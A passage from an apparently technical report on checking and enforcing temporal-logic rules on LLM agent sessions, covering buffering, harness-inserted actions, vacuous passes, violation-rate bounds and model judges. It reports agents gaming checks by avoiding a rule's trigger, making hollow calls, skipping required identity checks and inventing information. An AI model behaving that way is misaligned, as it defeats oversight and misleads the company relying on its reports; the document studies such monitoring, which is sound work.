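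The buffer also needs enough memory to hold the actions withheld during the wait. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* reports that edit automata with finitely many states can enforce only some regular properties, although ordinary finite automata can recognise all of them. A buffer of fixed size can't hold every action withheld during an arbitrarily long wait. An agent with a step budget has a known maximum wait, so memory is unlikely to be the obstacle.

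An agent needs the results of its calls, which makes buffering them difficult. In the support session, a buffering monitor would hold open(A) and everything after it until the agent closed A. The agent never closes A, so the monitor would discard all seven events. No ticket would remain open, but the customer would get no refund. In practice, the session would get stuck at the first call, because create_ticket returns a ticket number only after it executes, and the agent needs that number to propose the closing that would release the call.

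A call that executes immediately can't be buffered. Ray proves that a gate which decides on each irreversible action before it executes can't enforce the payment rule. If the gate allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and the payment can't be undone. If it blocks the payment, it may be interfering with an agent that would have confirmed. Letting the gate substitute a different action doesn't allow it to enforce any more rules.

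Buffering still works for calls whose results the agent doesn't need. Suppose a refund must follow every email that promises one (G(promise → F refund)). The harness can put the email in an outbox, return a "queued" status to the agent, and send the email once the refund has gone through. The customer then never receives a promise the agent fails to keep, but the email arrives after the refund instead of before it.

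It also works when the harness can produce results without making the effects permanent, as Tether does for shell commands. A harness could do this for a whole session by keeping the agent's changes in a database transaction and committing them only if no obligation is pending at the end. Nobody outside the session would see the changes until then, so the session couldn't include any step that depends on another person, such as getting a refund request approved.

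For F notify, a buffer isn't enough, and the monitor would have to insert the notification itself.

### Letting the harness act

Whether the harness can insert an action depends on the software around it. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024), which applies runtime enforcement to European data protection law, assigns each kind of event up to three capabilities. An event is observable if the system reports it to the enforcer, suppressable if the enforcer can prevent it, and causable if the enforcer can make it happen. Which of these apply depends on what the system can do and how it connects to the enforcer. A harness can cause close(A) if it has its own access to the ticket system, but not if it only relays the agent's calls.

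An enforcer that responds only to the system's actions does nothing while an agent is silent, even if a deadline is about to pass. In *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement*, Hublet, Lima and colleagues (2024) define a class of rules that can be enforced by an enforcer that acts without waiting for the system to act. They also give an algorithm for enforcing these rules and prove it sound. The rules are written in metric first-order temporal logic, the kind of logic MonPoly uses.

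In a later version of the design, shown in slides by Hublet and colleagues, the enforcer can both suppress and cause events after the system acts, but can only cause them after a clock tick. EnfGuard, the tool built on this design, also handles rules that include sums, counts and other calculations. *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (2025) reports that EnfGuard enforced realistic policies without special adaptation in tests on six benchmarks of real and synthetic policies and logs.

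Credentials show how this would work for an agent. If the agent receives temporary access keys, the rule might be

for every key c: G(issue(c) → F≤15 min revoke(c))

The harness stores each key with its time of issue and revokes it shortly before the 15 minutes are up, whether or not the agent is still making calls. A plain F revoke(c) sets no deadline, so the company would still have to choose a time to revoke the key, such as the moment the session ends.

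In the support session, the harness keeps a set of open tickets, which contains only A when the agent proposes its final answer. The harness closes A, sends the customer a standard email and then releases the answer. The original rules G(open(x) → F close(x)) and F notify are both true on the resulting trace. Both rules still hold if the agent crashes, provided the harness runs as a separate process and keeps the set on disk. The guarantee holds as long as the harness keeps running or restarts, and the ticket system and email server accept its calls.

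The company loses the connection between the action and the reason for it. A closed ticket normally means that someone has dealt with the complaint, but the harness closes A because the session is ending. Programmers have long used this kind of automatic clean-up for files, where it does no such harm, since closing a file means nothing more than releasing it. Other obligations of agents fall between these cases or lie beyond what a program can do:

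| Obligation | Can the harness discharge it? |
|---|---|
| close an opened file | yes, it needs only the file's identifier |
| revoke a temporary credential | yes, though calls still using the credential will fail |
| tell the customer that the session has ended | yes, with a standard text |
| close a complaint ticket | technically, but it can't tell whether the complaint is resolved |
| cite a source for every search | in part: it can list the pages retrieved, but not which claim each one supports |
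| explain correctly why a refund was refused | no, someone has to work out the explanation |
| obtain the customer's consent | no, only the customer can give it |

The harness can make the required call itself if a program can work out every argument from the log and the rule requires only that the call succeed. When the rule depends on the quality of the content, such as an explanation, the harness could use a second language model to write it. That model can make the same mistakes as the agent, so the explanation would still be unverified.

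For a complaint ticket, a better action for the harness is to assign it to a member of staff. The rule then becomes G(open(x) → F (close(x) ∨ assigned(x))), which the harness can fulfil without marking an unresolved complaint as closed.

### What the end-of-run check still adds

The end-of-run check should still use the original formulas with any of these measures, because a session can satisfy a converted rule and still violate the original.

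| Measure in place | What the check can still find |
|---|---|
| deadline of k events | a ticket opened in the last few events and left open when the session ended |
| condition on finishing | obligations left by sessions that crashed or ran out of budget |
| holding calls back | a missing notification, or calls that the harness discarded, if the log also records proposals |
| action by the harness | actions that the harness tried and failed to perform, and obligations that it can't discharge |

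The log must also record who performed each action. If the harness closed ticket A, the ticket rule is true on the full trace but false on the trace of the agent's own calls. The full trace shows whether any ticket was left open, and the agent's own trace shows how often the harness had to step in. The company needs to know how often that happens before it relies on the agent for complaints the harness can't settle.

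## What does a pass or a fail on recorded sessions show about the agent?

When a session passes the ticket rule, the checker has shown that one trace satisfies one formula. Anyone who repeats the calculation with the same atom values will get the same verdict. The company usually also wants to know whether the agent did what the rule's author wanted and whether it will do so in future sessions. Answering either question requires evidence beyond the verdict.

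### Passes without an obligation

G(open → F close) is true of every session in which the agent opens no ticket, because "open" is false at every position, which makes the implication true. Logicians call such a pass vacuous. The verdict is correct, since the agent left no ticket open, but it is not evidence of how the agent handles tickets.

The remedy is to report how often each rule applied. The table does this for 300 sessions with invented figures:

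| Rule | Sessions that triggered it | Obligations | Sessions that failed | Pass rate, all sessions | Pass rate, triggered sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| every opened ticket is closed | 30 | 48 | 3 | 99% | 90% |
| every search is followed by a citation | 240 | 1,150 | 12 | 96% | 95% |
| the customer is notified | 300 | 300 | 12 | 96% | 96% |
| every outage is reported | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | – |

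The ticket rule has a higher overall pass rate than the notification rule, but the agent left a ticket open in one of every ten sessions that had tickets. Counting triggered sessions and obligations takes little compute. A session triggers the ticket rule if F open is true of its trace, and each opened ticket is one obligation. F notify has no trigger, so its count includes every session.

The last row could mean that no outage occurred, or that the outage atom never matches the message the ticket system sends. Running the checker on a trace with a known outage would show which is true.

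An agent can also raise its pass rate by avoiding the trigger. If it answers complaints without opening tickets, it never fails the ticket rule. This matters most when the score is a training reward, as in AgentLTL. A second rule, G(complaint → F open), prevents this by requiring that a ticket eventually be opened after every complaint. A sudden drop in the number of obligations is a warning sign that the agent is avoiding the trigger.

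### Calls that achieve nothing

In a hollow fulfilment, the agent makes the required call but the call achieves nothing. For example, the agent closes a ticket without resolving the complaint, or sends the customer an empty email. The obligation was real and the formula is true, but the customer is no better off.

Stricter atoms remove some of these passes, but they can reject good work, such as an email that gives the refund amount as "forty dollars" when the pattern matches only "$40".

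An agent can also break a rule and still give the customer the right answer. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) reports 11 instances in which a customer-service agent did arithmetic in its reply instead of calling the required calculator tool. The sum printed in the paper, $248 + $259 = $507, is correct. Someone has to decide whether this counts as a failure before counting violations, and the answer depends on why the company wrote the rule.

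### Formulas that don't match the rule

A verdict can also mislead because the formula doesn't express the intended property. Many teams now ask a language model to write the formulas. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) presents VLTL-Bench, a benchmark that splits this task into steps. The best translator was right 100% of the time on the benchmark's three datasets when the atoms in each sentence had already been replaced by placeholders, as in "prop_1 until prop_2".

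Accuracy fell when systems also had to find the phrases that stand for atoms and match each to a condition in the environment. For example, "drop off the long chair to the loading dock" had to become deliver(bench, loading_dock). On the full task, the three systems tested got 26% to 60% of the formulas right. The models doing the matching were GPT-4.1-mini and older, and some of the phrasing is deliberately odd, so current models may do better. Elkoussy and Perez avoid the problem by having people write constraints directly over the tool names and arguments.

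In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six newer models translate each of 15 requirements from real software documents five times. The share of correct formulas ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. Of the roughly 115 wrong formulas, 23 could come out true when the requirement was violated. The sample is small, and Newcomb and Ochoa graded the formulas by hand.

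The models did worst on a requirement that permits a manual override except under two conditions, where only 17% of the formulas were right. The same mistake on a refund policy would look like this. "Refunds are allowed except on frozen accounts" becomes

G(¬frozen → refund_allowed)

On a frozen account the left side is false, so the formula is true whatever the agent does. The rule should have been G(frozen → ¬refund). Several models made this mistake repeatedly, so a majority vote among them would probably have kept it.

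Automatic filters can miss many wrong formulas. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) discard formulas that are true of every trace or of none. In their tests, 86% of the outputs passed this filter, but only 28% were equivalent to the reference formula, so at least two-thirds of the formulas that passed were wrong. Their translator builds on an older model, Flan-T5-XL, so the 28% is weak evidence about current models. But the filter has the same limits with any model. For example, F close passes it but is the wrong formula for the ticket rule.

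*LTLGuard* (2026) shows a similar gap with small models. With its full set of aids, 92.8% of Mistral-7B's formulas were well-formed, up from 10.0%, but only 38.5% had the right meaning. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck for agent safety, but they give most of their review's main claims the lowest rating for certainty of evidence.

A better safeguard is to test each formula on short traces whose correct verdicts are obvious. VLTL-Bench supplies one trace that should pass and one that should fail for every rule. Of the formulas the best system produced on its search-and-rescue dataset, 75.0% gave the right verdict on the trace that should pass and 79.4% on the trace that should fail, but only 54.4% were right on both. A company that tested only with traces that should pass would have accepted many wrong formulas.

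One pair isn't always enough either. The table compares three candidate formulas for a single ticket that can be reopened:

| Trace | Correct verdict | G(open → F close) | F close | F open → F close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open, close | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| open, lookup | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| lookup | pass | pass | **fail** | pass |
| open, close, open | fail | fail | **pass** | **pass** |

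The first two traces don't distinguish between the candidates. The third has no trigger, and the fourth has a second obligation after the first is met. Both are worth including for any response rule.

People should also compare the formulas with the policy text. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends checking that every relevant requirement has at least one formal rule (coverage) and that the text justifies every rule (faithfulness). Xiao and colleagues translate each formula back into English for a human reviewer. They leave the correctness of fully automatic translation to future work.

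### Estimating the violation rate

Suppose the formula is right and the passes aren't hollow. What do clean sessions show about future ones? Let p be the probability that a session violates the rule. If the sessions are independent, the probability of seeing no violation in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

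| Sessions, none with a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

A record of 300 clean sessions is compatible with a violation rate of up to about 1%. At any higher rate, 300 sessions would all be clean less than 5% of the time. One violation in 300 would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%. It would also prove that the agent, as configured, can break the rule, and later passes would not change that.

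Now suppose that only 30 of the 300 sessions opened a ticket. The upper bound on the violation rate across all sessions like these is still about 1%. But for sessions with a ticket, the evidence is only 30 sessions without a violation, so the bound is 9.5%. If a new product line raises the share of sessions that open a ticket to 80%, the bound across all sessions rises to 0.80 × 9.5% = 7.6%, even if the agent handles each ticket exactly as before.

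Treating every result as an independent trial is a strong assumption. Thirty sessions with ten tickets each are not 300 independent trials, because an agent that misunderstands the ticket tool will probably mishandle all ten tickets in a session. Running 30 tasks ten times each doesn't give 300 independent trials either if success depends mostly on the task. In both cases, the cautious choice is to use a sample size of n = 30.

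The bound also covers only the violations that the check detects. ContrAgent's contracts caught 75% of unsafe sessions in recorded SOPBench runs. If a check with that detection rate flags none of 300 sessions, the bound on the share of sessions that are unsafe is 0.99% ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.3%.

With many rules, some of the bounds will be too low by chance. For 20 rules, a company that wants 95% confidence in all the bounds together can replace 0.05 in the formula with 0.05 ÷ 20. The bound for 300 clean sessions then doubles to about 2%.

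### When the agent or its tasks change

The calculation assumes that future sessions come from the same process as the recorded ones. Changing the model breaks that assumption. In the customer-service sessions that Sharma and colleagues examined, o4-mini skipped a required identity check seven times in 140 sessions, whereas GPT-4.1 never did in 144. If the sessions are treated as independent, GPT-4.1's clean record gives an upper bound of about 2% on its rate of skipping the check. If o4-mini's seven lapses fell in different sessions, its rate was 5%. A company that switched from GPT-4.1 to o4-mini would have been wrong to expect the clean record to continue.

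A new prompt can matter as much. In the live SOPBench test, adding the written procedure to the prompt roughly tripled the share of forbidden tasks blocked. Task difficulty also matters. Without the procedure, the same agent handled 79% of forbidden tasks correctly when one or two constraints applied, and none when ten or more did.

After such a change, the count of clean sessions must restart from zero. The log should record the versions of the model, the prompt and the tools, so that nobody pools sessions from different agents. Old sessions can still supply tasks to rerun. They give no bound for sessions with an attacker, who picks inputs because they are likely to cause a failure.

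### Proofs over all runs

Passing sessions can lower the upper bound on how often a rule fails, but never to zero. To show that a rule fails in fewer than one session in a million, a company would need about three million sessions without a failure. Model checking supports a different kind of claim because it covers every path through a graph of the system's states and transitions, including rare paths that a sample would probably miss.

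For an agent, it is hard to decide which transitions the graph should have. The safest choice is to let the language model propose any call at any time. If the harness refuses unapproved refunds, every path then satisfies the refund rule, given the assumptions behind enforcement proofs. But F notify fails, because on some path the agent finishes without notifying anyone. It can be proved only by assuming that the agent eventually sends the notification, which is what the company wanted to find out. Recorded sessions are weaker evidence than a proof, but they come from the real agent rather than a model of it.

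In *The proof is in the spec*, an article on the blog of the company Runtime Verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) warn that a checked proof applies only to its own model and specification. They describe researchers asking Claude for a formal model of etcd's implementation of Raft, an algorithm that keeps copies of data consistent across servers. Claude's model was essentially the specification from the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code.

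Proofs can also be vacuous. In another of their examples, a model had to formalise the false step "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51" (the right answer is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the false conclusion became provable, much as the ticket rule holds in a session without tickets.

### Model judges that grade whole sessions

Sharma and colleagues' AgentPex instead uses language models both to find the rules and to check sessions against them. One set of model calls extracts rules from the agent's system prompt and tool descriptions, and predicts a plan for the task. For one airline session, this produced 68 rules about the agent's output and 36 about the order of its steps. Separate judges then compare the session with each group of rules and give scores from 0 to 100. The overall score is a weighted average, capped by the lowest score among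 the most important judges.

AgentPex checked 424 sessions from τ²-bench, which scores each session on the final state of the database and what the agent told the customer. Of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet sessions with a perfect score, 48 (83%) contained at least one procedural violation. The figure counts trivial violations as well as serious ones. In the session printed in the paper, the judges flagged overly polite phrasing and the agent's failure to look up the reservations again after cancelling two of them.

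That second objection concerns an eventuality, G(cancel → F recheck). AgentPex counted 30 skipped verifications by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is closer to a measurement of unmet obligations than anything published for the formula-based systems. However, the paper doesn't report how many actions called for a verification, so a rate can't be calculated. Also, the requirement in the printed example came from a plan that a model predicted, and may not be in the airline's policy.

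Many of the violations the judges found could be detected without a judge. Of the 723 counted for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 449 consisted of writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, and ContrAgent used a formula to detect the same behavior in Claude 3.7. Only the judges caught problems in the wording of the agent's messages, namely subjective comments, fabricated information, and information the agent had no source for. Xiao and colleagues limited their 37 rules for this benchmark to ones a program can check from tool names, arguments and call order.

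| | ContrAgent's formulas | AgentPex's judges |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the rules | written with a model's help, reviewed by people | extracted by a model |
| Typical finds | wrong order, forbidden or missing calls | the same, plus misleading or invented statements |
| Same session checked twice | same verdict | not measured |
| Cost of checking | 0.16 ms per call in one test | 139 seconds and $0.019 per session |

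Judging 10,000 sessions would cost about $190, so price is rarely the obstacle. It would also take 386 hours of model time, but a company can spread that over parallel requests. A more serious weakness is that the scores are hard to reproduce. Sharma and colleagues ran the judges at a temperature of 1.0, which makes outputs vary, and scored each session only once. If the violation rate moves from 4% to 6% between two versions of an agent, nobody can tell from such scores how much of the change comes from the judge. A formula gives the same verdict every time it checks the same session, even if that verdict is wrong.

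There is little evidence on how accurate the judges are. Human annotators reviewed 13 violations flagged by one judge and found no false alarms. By the calculation used above for clean sessions, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. The annotators reviewed only two sessions that the judge had passed, so the rate of missed violations is unknown.

Neither paper runs both methods on the same sessions, but the R-Judge benchmark allows a direct comparison with other judges. ContrAgent's contracts had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 91.8%, and the human baseline is about 89%. GPT-4o as a judge scored 74.4%, but it dates from 2024, so its score understates what a current judge could do. AgentAuditor, a judge that uses a Gemini 2 model and a memory of earlier cases, outperformed the contracts. In the unsafe records that the contracts missed, the harm lay in the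 meaning of the text.

A judge is therefore better than a list of patterns when fulfilment depends on meaning. Matching patterns cannot establish whether an email explains a refused refund correctly, or whether a citation supports the sentence before it. A judge can also detect a failure that nobody wrote a rule for.

However, the judge doesn't have to grade the whole session. Sharma and colleagues suggest separating rules that a program can check from those that need semantic judgement. For the rule "every refused refund is explained", a program can find each refusal and the later messages to that customer. If there are no such messages, the session fails without a judge. Otherwise, the judge reads only those messages.
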